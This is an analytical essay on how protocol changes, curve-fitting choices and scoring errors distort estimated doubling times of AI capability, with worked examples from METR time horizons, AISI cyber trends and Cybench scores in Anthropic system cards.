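A reporting mistake can look like a change in scoring. In OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's test of finding flaws in open-source software, the June card reports that Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash on 61.5% of targets, while the July card gives 38.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the July figure is probably the share of targets it didn't crash. Opus 5 scored 79.4%, which is a gain of about 18 points over the June figure but 41 over the July one.

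### METR's logistic curve

A time horizon depends on a further choice, the curve that turns successes and failures into minutes. METR models the probability that an AI model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The parameter $h$ is the 50% horizon, because at $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Setting $P(t)$ equal to a chosen probability $p$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at that probability:

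$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. If the 50% horizon is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes with a slope of 1 and just under 4 minutes with a slope of 0.5.

METR fits each AI model separately, choosing the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make its results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero shows that the best fit must satisfy

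$$\sum_t w_t\,P(t) = \sum_t w_t\,S_t$$

where $S_t$ is the share of attempts that succeeded on task $t$ and $w_t$ is the task's weight. In other words, the weighted number of successes predicted by the curve must equal the number achieved.

This condition explains why a change in slope moves horizons. For example, we could fit a steep curve and a shallow one to the same results from an invented suite of 11 equally weighted tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 minutes.

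| Model | Average number of tasks solved | Horizon with slope 1.5 | Horizon with slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 2.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Middling | 5.5 | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Strong | 9 | 6.6 hours | 10.6 hours |

Most tasks are too long for the weak model. A shallower curve predicts more successes on them, so the horizon must shrink to keep the total at 2. For the strong model, most tasks are short, so the shallower curve predicts more failures and the horizon must grow. The gap between the models is 7.2 doublings with the steep curve and 8.6 with the shallow one, so the same results give a 19% steeper trend.

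### The correction of March 2026

METR's estimates contained an error of this kind until 3 March 2026. When fitting each curve, its software subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, a technique called regularization that discourages extreme values. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. It tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep.

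Removing the error shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, and had less effect on older models. The error had also generally lowered 80% horizons, especially for older models, so it had made both trends too steep. METR's January doubling times of 131 and 89 days include the error, so they are probably a little too short.

Mixing scores from before and after the correction causes a different error. Suppose one model has a corrected horizon of 4 hours and another, released four months later, has 8 hours, giving a doubling time of four months. If the first model's score comes from an old chart that shows 5 hours, the doubling time appears to be 5.9 months. The mixture understates progress here, although the old method exaggerated it.

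### How much Claude Opus 4.6's horizon can move

METR's standard estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR calculated how much that estimate would change under other reasonable choices, and most of them lowered it.

Using only METR's private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which equals about three months of progress on METR's January trend. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the difference for Opus 4.6 comes from RE-Bench, where it always succeeded on one task that Claude Opus 4.5 always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result reflects how much a few tasks can matter. Whatever the reason, the choice of tasks affects the newest point far more than the others, and so affects the slope.

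The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizons. METR tried several alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and one with the same slope for every model. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In METR's tests, the common slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a common slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so both trends have the same doubling time.

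The standard curve can give a better set of results a lower score. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Upper and lower bounds on a success rate, such as those from counting cheating runs as successes or as failures, therefore don't necessarily give bounds on a horizon.

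Errors in human completion times add to the uncertainty. The longest times in a suite are likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR added artificial errors to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the error-free horizon. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only. These estimates are rough, since METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. It found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

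METR notes that reasonable scoring and curve-fitting choices generally produce estimates within its confidence intervals, which are very wide. These choices can still distort a trend because they tend to lower the newest models' horizons while leaving older models' horizons unchanged. Opus 4.6 is particularly sensitive to them because it performs near the upper limit of the suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours.

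### Why a new fit means refitting every point

A published horizon isn't enough to calculate the result of a different fit, because that result depends on how often the model succeeded on each task, and models with the same published horizon can succeed on different tasks. The correction can also have opposite signs for weak and strong models, as it did in March, so no constant adjustment can replace a refit. Whenever the curve, the penalty, the weights or the human times change, evaluators must refit every point in the series from raw results. Refitting takes computing time but no new runs, so it also works for withdrawn models.

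If the raw results are unpublished, the person building the series should ask the tester to refit the curve or to release the success rate and human time for each task. If the tester refuses, the next best choice is an older edition of the series that covers all the models with one fit. A known error in that fit is acceptable if its direction is clear. For example, METR's uncorrected scores exaggerate the slope, so they still give a rough upper limit on growth for the tasks and type of curve that METR used.

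Sometimes the newest models have scores only under the new fit. If models of similar ability have scores under both fits, one can adjust the old scores by the range of those models' changes, as after a change of scaffold. Similar ability matters because in the invented suite, a change calculated from the weak model would move the strong model's horizon in the wrong direction. Without suitable models, the series has to break at the change of fit.

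Publishing both the 50% and 80% horizons helps a little, because together they reveal the slope:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln (H_{50}/H_{80})}$$

METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6, 12 hours and about 70 minutes, imply a slope of 0.6. From these, anyone can calculate the horizon at 90% or any other probability under the same fit, which is useful if one source reports 50% horizons and another 80%. But many different patterns of success could have produced the same two horizons, so they aren't enough to calculate what another curve would have given.

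## Testing whether an apparent acceleration comes from the protocol

A trend accelerates if its doubling time shortens over the series. Refitting all the results with one curve removes one cause of false accelerations, but the series may contain other protocol changes. Their effect on the trend depends on whether they are sudden or gradual and whether they make the test easier or harder.

### Jumps, drifts and stricter tests

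Suppose a tester measures many evenly spaced models over $T$ months and at some point switches to an easier protocol, which raises every later horizon by $d$ doublings. Let $f$ be the share of the period before the switch. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance between the dates and the log horizons, divided by the variance of the dates. The dates have a variance of $T^2/12$, and their covariance with the jump is $d f(1-f)T/2$, so the jump adds

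$$\frac{6f(1-f)\,d}{T}$$

doublings a month to the slope. A jump at the midpoint has the largest effect, $1.5d/T$. If the true doubling time is 6 months, $T$ is 24 and $d$ is 1, the fitted slope is $1/6 + 1.5/24 = 0.229$ doublings a month, which is a doubling time of about 4.4 months. (The formula assumes many models. With only four, a midpoint jump adds $1.2d/T$.)

If the same gain builds up evenly over the whole period, it adds only $d/T$. The table shows how several kinds of protocol change would affect fitted doubling times, in months, when the models' true doubling time is always 6 months.

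| Effect of the protocol on horizons | Line through both years | First year only | Second year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One doubling added at 12 months | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One doubling added at 18 months | 4.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| One doubling added gradually over both years | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| One doubling added gradually in the second year | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| One doubling removed at 12 months | 9.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

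A jump at 12 months makes the two-year trend too steep, but lines fitted separately to each year still have the correct slope. If the jump comes at 18 months instead, it falls inside the second year, and the doubling time appears to shorten from 6 months to 3.4. Short windows exaggerate the effect because the same jump is spread over fewer months.

A jump can be visible on the chart, but fitting a single line through all the points makes it harder to see. With a one-doubling jump at the midpoint, the points just before it lie half a doubling below the line, those just after it lie half a doubling above, and the rest are closer. Ordinary differences between models can be that large. A gradual change, such as steadily improving elicitation, produces no jump.

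Stricter testing can instead hide a real acceleration. Suppose models really improve faster in the second year, with a doubling time of 4 months instead of 6, which gives three doublings instead of two. If the tester gradually tightens the rules on cheating over the same year, and this removes one doubling, the chart shows steady growth with a doubling time of 6 months.

### The tests, in order

The easiest test is to label each point on the chart with the protocol used. A vertical line at the date of a protocol change isn't enough, because the horizontal axis usually shows when developers released the models, not when the tester ran them. An old model tested late may have been run under a newer protocol than the models next to it on the chart.

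AISI labels the charts in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview with the test settings. On the easier tasks, it averaged 10 runs for models up to Claude Opus 4 and 5 runs from GPT-5 onwards, always with up to 2.5 million tokens. The change in the number of runs affects only the noise. On the harder tasks, it allowed up to 50 million tokens for models since August 2025. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, whereas Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time. If the older models had only 2.5 million tokens, part of that rise comes from the larger token budget.

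When a jump coincides with a protocol change, the next step is to check whether the overlap models jump too. Suppose a new model scores 1.2 doublings above the old trend after a change of scaffold. If overlap models of similar ability gained 0.9 doublings from the new scaffold, only about 0.3 are attributable to the new model. If they gained 0.1, most of the jump comes from the model. Overlap models much weaker than the new one are a poor guide, since newer models often gain more from the same change.

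One can also fit a separate line within each protocol, so that a jump in scores between protocols doesn't affect the estimated slopes. This makes the estimate of any acceleration much less precise. If the doubling time falls from 6 months to 4, the slope rises by 0.083 doublings a month. With ten models evenly spaced over two years, five under each protocol, and a scatter of 0.3 doublings around the trend, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is 0.05, so a real acceleration of that size would often fail to show up clearly.

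A leave-one-out test, which refits the trend with each model dropped in turn, shows whether the trend depends on one unusual result. It can't detect a protocol change that raises many scores together. For example, if the scores of ten evenly spaced models truly double every 6 months, but a protocol change also doubles the scores of the last five, the fitted doubling time is 4.5 months. Leaving out any one model still gives between 4.4 and 4.5 months.

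The effect of model selection should be tested separately. Many trends include only "frontier" models, often defined as those that beat every earlier score. Under this rule, one lucky score can exclude several later models. A looser rule might include the best model from each leading developer. If the two rules give different doubling times, the choice of rule needs to be justified.

The start date can matter even more. A chart from Lyptus Research, reproduced by The Decoder, gives a doubling time for hacking ability of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. This may reflect a real acceleration, but someone who saw 9.8 months from one group and 5.7 months from another, and overlooked the start dates, would think the pace had just changed.

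Progress also looks faster than it was if an analyst plots the score of a later, stronger checkpoint at the release date of the first checkpoint with the same name. The analyst should give each checkpoint its own date and fit the trend once with the earlier checkpoint and once with the later one.

If the apparent acceleration rests on one high point, the raw success rates can show whether the curve fit produced it. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take a person between 1 and 4 hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons that year. Solving one or two more of them could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. One commenter on the post compared Claude Opus 4.5's success rates at each task length with those of earlier models. He judged by eye that Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead of the trend,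 whereas its published horizon put it 4.5 months ahead, and he attributed much of the difference to the fitted curve.

Other commenters there refitted the whole series with different methods. A METR employee used a straight line instead of the logistic curve, another commenter looked only at tasks near each model's horizon, and both still found exponential growth. A long trend is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of curve than a single jump, but most claims of a recent acceleration are based on only a few data points.

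### Trying every defensible combination

These tests change one choice at a time, but choices can interact, so the last step is to calculate the doubling time for every defensible combination and publish the whole range.

Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by reanalyzing a study which had found that the effect of fertility during the menstrual cycle on women's religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships. Reaching that result required deciding which days counted as fertile, whether a woman who was dating counted as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed the reasonable options for five such decisions and removed 60 inconsistent combinations from the resulting 180. The finding was statistically significant in only 7 of the remaining 120.

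Steegen et al.'s multiverse analysis has no pass mark. It shows how much the result varies and which decisions change it most, so that researchers know what to measure better next time. Steegen et al. also note that choosing the analysis in advance doesn't replace a multiverse. Fixing the target quantity early prevents an analyst from picking the steepest trend, but the result may still depend on arbitrary choices made in good faith.

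The main weakness of a large multiverse is that many poor estimates can obscure a correct one. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated data in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined every choice of measure, control variable and outlier rule, which produced 1,216 estimates with a median of 0.01. Some combinations used poor measures, and others controlled for variables that changed the question or biased the answer. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the choices they could justify, two separate sets of six estimates remained.

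Their framework separates choices where the options are equivalent, choices where one option is known to be better, and choices where nobody knows which is better. Only equivalent options should be pooled, which for a capability series might mean two curves that predict held-out results equally well. METR's fit from before March 2026 should be excluded because METR has corrected the error. Scores at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens measure different things and need separate ranges, as do scores with safeguards on and off. Where nobody knows which option is better, as with some estimates of human completion times, the results should appear separately.

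Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, doubt that such sorting always settles the matter, since researchers may disagree about which choices are equivalent or classify them to suit their conclusion. They also warn against reading the range of results as probabilities. If nine combinations out of ten show an acceleration, that doesn't make the chance of a real acceleration 90%, because the nine may share the same flaw.

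### A small multiverse from METR's data

For a real example, one can test whether horizons grew faster during 2025 than before, using the seven models compared earlier on METR's two suites, TH1 and TH1.1.

The later period runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November and includes five models. The earlier period runs from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4 has two versions, from March and November 2023, and either could be left out. On TH1.1, METR ran the March version with its old software, which is a good reason to leave that version out. The table gives doubling times from lines fitted to METR's January 2026 figures by release date.

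| Suite | Versions of GPT-4 included | Earlier period | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Both | 205 days | 122 days |
| TH1 | March only | 211 days | 122 days |
| TH1 | November only | 175 days | 122 days |
| TH1.1 | Both | 163 days | 118 days |
| TH1.1 | March only | 174 days | 118 days |
| TH1.1 | November only | 117 days | 118 days |

Growth is 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast in 2025 as in earlier years in five of the six rows, and no faster in the last one. The two suites give nearly the same growth rate for 2025 but different rates for the years before it, so the size of the acceleration depends mostly on how well the 2023 models scored. The three TH1.1 rows also differ from one another, so discarding TH1 as the worse suite wouldn't settle the size of the acceleration.

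The last row may not be the right one, because its earlier period has only two models, and one of them has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, in the range where a small change in ability produces a large change in minutes. Adding other 2024 models that METR has tested would make the earlier rate more certain. With these seven models alone, the acceleration is likely but not established. The most useful extra data would be more TH1.1 scores for old models.

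### AISI's cyber trend

AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which looks like a clear acceleration. The token cap and simple scaffold were meant to keep results comparable over time, so a sudden protocol change is a less likely explanation than usual.

AISI also ran a leave-one-out test. Dropping any single model from the February estimate changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model is responsible for the fast pace. The test cannot detect errors that the models share. They all attempted the same tasks, and only six of those take an expert 8 hours or more. The test also doesn't check the comparison with the November estimate of 8 months, because that would require dropping models from the November estimate too.

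The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, but AISI gave no start date for the November estimate when it announced the revision. Suppose both began in December 2024 and the models were evenly spaced. The formula for a jump then implies that the models added in the last three months would have to lie about 1.2 doublings above the old line on average, with horizons 2.3 times as long as it predicted. That is possible, but if the November estimate included earlier years, when horizons grew more slowly, part of the change comes from the different start date.

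Other groups' results are better evidence that the pace is fast than that it has changed. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate of roughly 5 months for hacking tasks, based on five benchmarks and single attempts. That estimate came five months before AISI's figure of 8 months. If the pace was already that fast in mid-2025, AISI's revision may partly correct an estimate that was too slow. This is only a possibility, because the two groups used different tasks.

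Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both of AISI's trend lines. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a chart whose vertical axis extends to 4 days, although AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. The upper ends of the two models' intervals are so high because a model that solves nearly every task would get much the same results whether its horizon was 15 hours or 150.

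The lower ends of the intervals are more informative, but they also depend on few tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. A model that reliably solved only 80% of tasks that long and always failed the rest would still have a 26% chance of solving all six. Mythos Preview's success on the many shorter tasks makes a short horizon less plausible. Fitting the trend with both new models at the bottom of their intervals gives a cautious minimum for the growth rate, because raising the latest points can only make the line steeper.

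Two high points aren't enough to show whether the growth rate has changed. A single jump followed by growth at the old rate would at first look the same as a lasting acceleration, and AISI said in May 2026 that it couldn't tell which had happened. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's series only changes AISI's estimate for software tasks from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

AISI's results in simulated networks also depend on which checkpoint is used. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two models with the same 45% success rate would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a difference between checkpoints, because only the newer one completed it. AISI doesn't use either network to estimate time horizons, so these results can't be converted into doublings.

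The same is true of AISI's latest result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April, when it reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI sees no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down".

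GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same network as the other models, so differences in task difficulty can't explain why it failed and they succeeded. But with a single all-or-nothing goal, a modest improvement can move the score from 0 to 100%. The protocol also differs greatly from the narrow suite's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 29 times the narrow suite's cap, and mentions a faulty router that gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. Although the result is strong evidence of a new ability, it therefore provides only weak evidence about the doubling time.

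AISI's main conclusion in May was that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in months rather than years, and every estimate here supports it. The evidence also supports a doubling time of about 4 to 5 months from late 2024 to February 2026, at 2.5 million tokens. It is unknown how much of the change from 8 months to 4.7 months came from faster progress. AISI could narrow this down by refitting the November and February sets of models with the same start date, selection rule and curve.

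### Must an acceleration survive every harmonization?

A cautious analyst might accept an acceleration only if it appears under every harmonization, meaning every way of putting the scores on a common basis. This protects well against false alarms, because a jump caused by a larger token budget disappears when all the models have the same budget, and a jump caused by a new suite disappears when the tester reruns the old models on that suite.

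However, some common protocols can't detect a real acceleration. A cap of 2.5 million tokens misses part of the growth that AISI found at 50 million. If the best models nearly always solve the shared tasks, their scores can hardly rise any further.

The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the analyst adds more checks. If a real acceleration passes each of five independent checks 80% of the time, it passes all five only 33% of the time. Checks on the same scores aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher. But a critic could still make most accelerations fail by adding noisy checks.

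A better rule is to require the acceleration to survive only those harmonizations that measure the target quantity and have room to show a change. If the newest models often run out of tokens or score close to 100% under a protocol, steady growth under that protocol is not evidence against an acceleration. If the target quantity is performance with 50 million tokens, an acceleration at that budget counts even if it doesn't appear at 2.5 million. The analyst should decide which harmonizations qualify before seeing the doubling times, so that the exceptions don't become a way to discard unwelcome results.

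An acceleration that appears despite a restrictive protocol deserves extra weight. If AISI used the same low cap for both estimates, the cap is more likely to have hidden part of the change from 8 months to 4.7 months than to have created it. Other explanations, such as different start dates, remain possible.

When the qualifying harmonizations disagree about whether progress accelerated, the data can't settle the question. This doesn't show that progress is steady. A government can prepare without waiting for the answer by planning for the shortest doubling time in the published range, and the analyst can tell it which choice produced that figure.

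## A worked series: Cybench scores in Anthropic's system cards

Cybench is a good benchmark for a complete worked example because Anthropic has reported scores on it for models released over more than a year and has changed its protocol several times.

The benchmark has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams of hackers race to break into specially built systems and retrieve a flag from each. Seventeen tasks come from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. In one HKCert task, the agent must find a username and password left in a website's files, then get past the second login check by exploiting a careless comparison in the code. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and 24 hours 54 minutes on the hardest. *Cybench* tested eight models in 2024. The best solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints, and none solved a task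 that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

### The scores in the cards

Since November 2025, Anthropic's cards have given pass@1, and several models appear in more than one card.

| Model | Opus 4.5 card, 39 tasks | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards, 37 tasks | Mythos Preview card, 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 90% | 96% |
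| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 100% |

In the last column, Mythos Preview had 10 attempts per task and the other three models had 30. Anthropic states only Mythos Preview's score in the text of that card and shows the others as bars on a chart. The figures for those bars come from *Section 3*, an unofficial online summary of the card's cyber chapter. The summary's scores for a neighbouring chart match those in Anthropic's text, so its Cybench figures are probably right too.

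Before November 2025, Anthropic used a different measure. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 tasks by this rule, and Claude Opus 4 solved 16. Anthropic's original card for Claude 4 (page 123) and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (page 36) also have Cybench sections, but the series below takes the scores for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 from later cards because those show each model beside a newer one.

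The tools changed less than the measure did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all had a code editor, Anthropic's multi-session terminal tool, and Kali Linux, which comes with hacking software. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched off the built-in reasoning mode but gave the model a "think" tool that let it reason between steps.

### Three scores for one model

Opus 4.5 scored 82%, 79% and 89% in three successive cards. Each card covers fewer tasks than the one before, so we first check whether the omitted tasks explain the changes. The cards don't list those tasks, so this check assumes that each set is a subset of the previous one.

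A score of 82% on 39 tasks is equivalent to solving 32 tasks. Even if Opus 4.5 always solved the two tasks that Anthropic removed, it would still have 30 out of 37, or 81%, so removing them can't fully explain the fall to 79%. Anthropic may have rerun the model, tested a different snapshot, or left out a different selection of tasks.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic documents the cause of the rise to 89%. It found correct submissions that the grader had marked as wrong, and it warns that scores may not match earlier ones as a result. *Section 3* leaves out this warning, so someone who reads only that summary could take 89% as simply a correction of an outdated figure, or as evidence of a better model.

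Removing tasks accounts for only part of the rise. A score of 79% on 37 tasks equals 29.2 tasks solved. If Opus 4.5 always failed the two tasks that Anthropic removed next, it would score 29.2 out of 35, or 84%. At least 5 of the 10 extra points must therefore come from better grading or some other change in the test. If it always solved those two tasks, those changes would have to add 3.9 solved tasks, or 11 points.

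The scores for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also rose, by 7 and 6 points respectively. Anthropic doesn't describe any improvement to the models between cards, yet Opus 4.5's score rose by 10 points, almost as much as the 11-point gap between it and Opus 4.6 in the Mythos Preview card.

### Whether Opus 4.6's 100% is pass@1

Accounts of Opus 4.6's perfect score disagree. AI World, a news site, describes it as pass@30, while *Section 3* labels it pass@1.

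Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to different cards. In Opus 4.6's own card, Anthropic reports a pass@1 of 93% and adds that the model reaches 100% with 30 trials. The 100% in the Mythos Preview card is a separate result. It can't be pass@30, because the same chart gives Sonnet 4.6 a score of 96%, and Anthropic had already reported a pass@30 of 100% for that model. Neither removing tasks nor accepting more correct answers would lower that score.

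The cards contribute to this confusion. Anthropic writes in the general description of its cyber tests that it reports success on "pass@30 trials", but the Cybench sections give average pass@1. The chart also rounds scores to two decimal places, so a bar labelled 1.00 could represent any score from 99.5% upwards, and Opus 4.6 may have failed up to 5 of its 1,050 attempts.

### An outside run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

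Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 17.5% on Princeton University's *Cybench* leaderboard, solving 7 of the 40 tasks. The leaderboard lists two runs with the same score, so luck probably had little effect. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports a score about twice as high, with the model solving about a third of the challenges.

Extra attempts could explain the whole gap. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the model's results on other hacking challenges as "between pass@5 and pass@30". A model with a pass@1 of 17.5% can have a pass@5 anywhere from 17.5% to 62%, so a score of one third is well within that range even if both testers used identical set-ups.

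The Princeton runs probably didn't get as much out of the model as Anthropic's did. Anthropic refined its tools to get the best out of its own model, and also tested a version without safeguards. The Princeton runs cost $16.95 on average, or 42 cents per task, which suggests short attempts. Refusals are a less likely explanation. The Cybench paper reports only five in its 2024 tests, all from Claude 3 Opus, after the models were told that they were taking part in a security assessment.

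Scores from outside runs also differ. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 10% in the creators' tests and 20% at Princeton, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 7.5% in the creators' tests and zero at Princeton. These differences amount to only three or four of the 40 tasks, but they go in opposite directions, so no single correction could convert one set of scores into the other.

The Princeton figure shouldn't be joined to Anthropic's later scores, as AI World's account appears to do. It starts with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matches Princeton's score and not Anthropic's, then continues through the 60s, 70s and 90s to 100% for Mythos Preview.

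### Three versions of the series

The naive splice below uses one published score for each model. The same-protocol version uses only the 37-task scores, the longest run of pass@1 results on the same set of tasks.

The bounded version has a stated target quantity: mean pass@1 on the 35 tasks in the Mythos Preview card, with corrected grading. It includes measured scores where they exist and ranges elsewhere. (Sonnet 4.6 is left out because Opus 4.6 came out in the same month and scored higher.)

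| Model | Release | Naive splice | Same protocol | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 17.5% | | 1–50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 46% | | 1–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | | 1–66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | 60% | 58–75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
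| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | | 100% |

Opus 4.1 solved 18 of its 35 tasks between 1 and 30 times each, so its average success rate across all 35 was between 1.7% and 51%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the same 35 tasks in 2026. Both sets were drawn from the same 40 tasks, so they share at least 30 and differ by at most five. If the 2026 set replaced five tasks that Opus 4.1 failed with five it would always have solved, its score on that set could be as high as 23 out of 35, or 66%. If the 2026 set instead replaced five tasks it solved with five it would always have failed, its score could be as low as about 1%.

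The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also assumes that the figure of a third allows up to 30 attempts and covers at least 35 tasks.

Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% on 37 tasks, which is equivalent to solving 22.2 of them. Removing two tasks leaves between 20.2 and 22.2. The grading errors and other changes made a difference of at most 3.9 tasks for Opus 4.5, and probably no more than that for Sonnet 4.5, because a weaker model submits fewer correct answers for a faulty grader to reject. Sonnet 4.5's score on the target protocol is therefore between 20.2 and 26.1 out of 35, or 58% to 75%.

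The three versions imply different rates of progress. The table gives gains in percentage points per month, counting whole calendar months.

| Period | Naive splice | Same protocol | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to September 2025 | 6.1 | | 1 to 11 |
| September to November 2025 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 7 to 16 |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| February to April 2026 | 3.5 | | Not measurable |

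In the naive splice, the pace of progress nearly doubles in the autumn of 2025. The same-protocol scores confirm that the autumn gain was fast, but they don't start early enough to show whether it was faster than before. The bounded series does start early enough, but it is consistent with either a slowdown or a speedup. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true pass@1 was 1% and Sonnet 4.5's was 75%, the pace fell from 11 points a month to 7. If they were 50% and 58%, it rose from 1 point a month to 16.

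In the addendum, Opus 4.1 solved two more tasks than Opus 4 under the same protocol, a gain of 1.9 points a month. This rate can't be compared with the later figures to show an acceleration, because it is based on tasks solved in at least one of 30 attempts.

Every version of the series shows a large overall improvement. Over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the naive splice rises by 6.3 points a month, and the bounded series rises by between 4 and 8.

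The naive splice also puts Mythos Preview 7 points above Opus 4.6. That whole gap comes from the change in protocol, because the two models have the same score when Anthropic reports them side by side.

### Where the series has to stop

All three versions slow down after November 2025, mainly because few tasks were left to solve. Opus 4.5 scored 89% on the 35 tasks, so no later model could gain more than 11 points.

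The trend looks different in failure rates than in success rates. On the 37 tasks, the failure rate fell from 40% to 21% in two months, then from 21% to 7% in three, which are similar proportional declines per month. On the 35 tasks with corrected grading, it fell from 11% for Opus 4.5 to 0.5% or less for Opus 4.6, a factor of more than 20. The change between the same two models can therefore look like a slowdown, steady progress or a sharp acceleration, depending on the scale and the grader. When scores are near 100%, the result depends on how the grader treated a handful of attempts.

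The bounded series can measure gains only up to Opus 4.6, and the measured gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is a minimum because Opus 4.6 scored close to 100%. Epoch AI's rule of using only scores between 10% and 90% would end the series at Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview belongs in the table but not in a fitted trend. It succeeded on all 350 attempts, but a model that fails 0.5% of the time would do the same in about one in six tests of that size, so Cybench can't show whether Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6.

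Other tests suggest that it is. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a general description of each weakness. On its 1,507 tasks, Anthropic reports 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6, and *Section 3* also gives 51% for Opus 4.5. Scores therefore rose by 5.3 points a month from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by 8 points a month from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Over the same months, the Cybench series shows progress slowing and then stopping.

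CyberGym scores should start a new series rather than extend this one. Linking the two would require models that were scored on both tests and had room to improve on each. Opus 4.6 is at the Cybench ceiling and Sonnet 4.6 is close to it, which leaves only Opus 4.5. Scores from one model aren't enough to establish whether the relationship between the tests is the same for weaker models.

### Notes for the published table

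Anyone who publishes the bounded series should print notes like these beneath it.

- The scores cover 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. Anthropic attributes the omissions to problems with its infrastructure and doesn't name the missing tasks. On the full set, Mythos Preview's score could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%.
- The scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from an unofficial reading of Anthropic's chart. The 100% for Opus 4.6 is pass@1 and may be rounded up from 99.5%.
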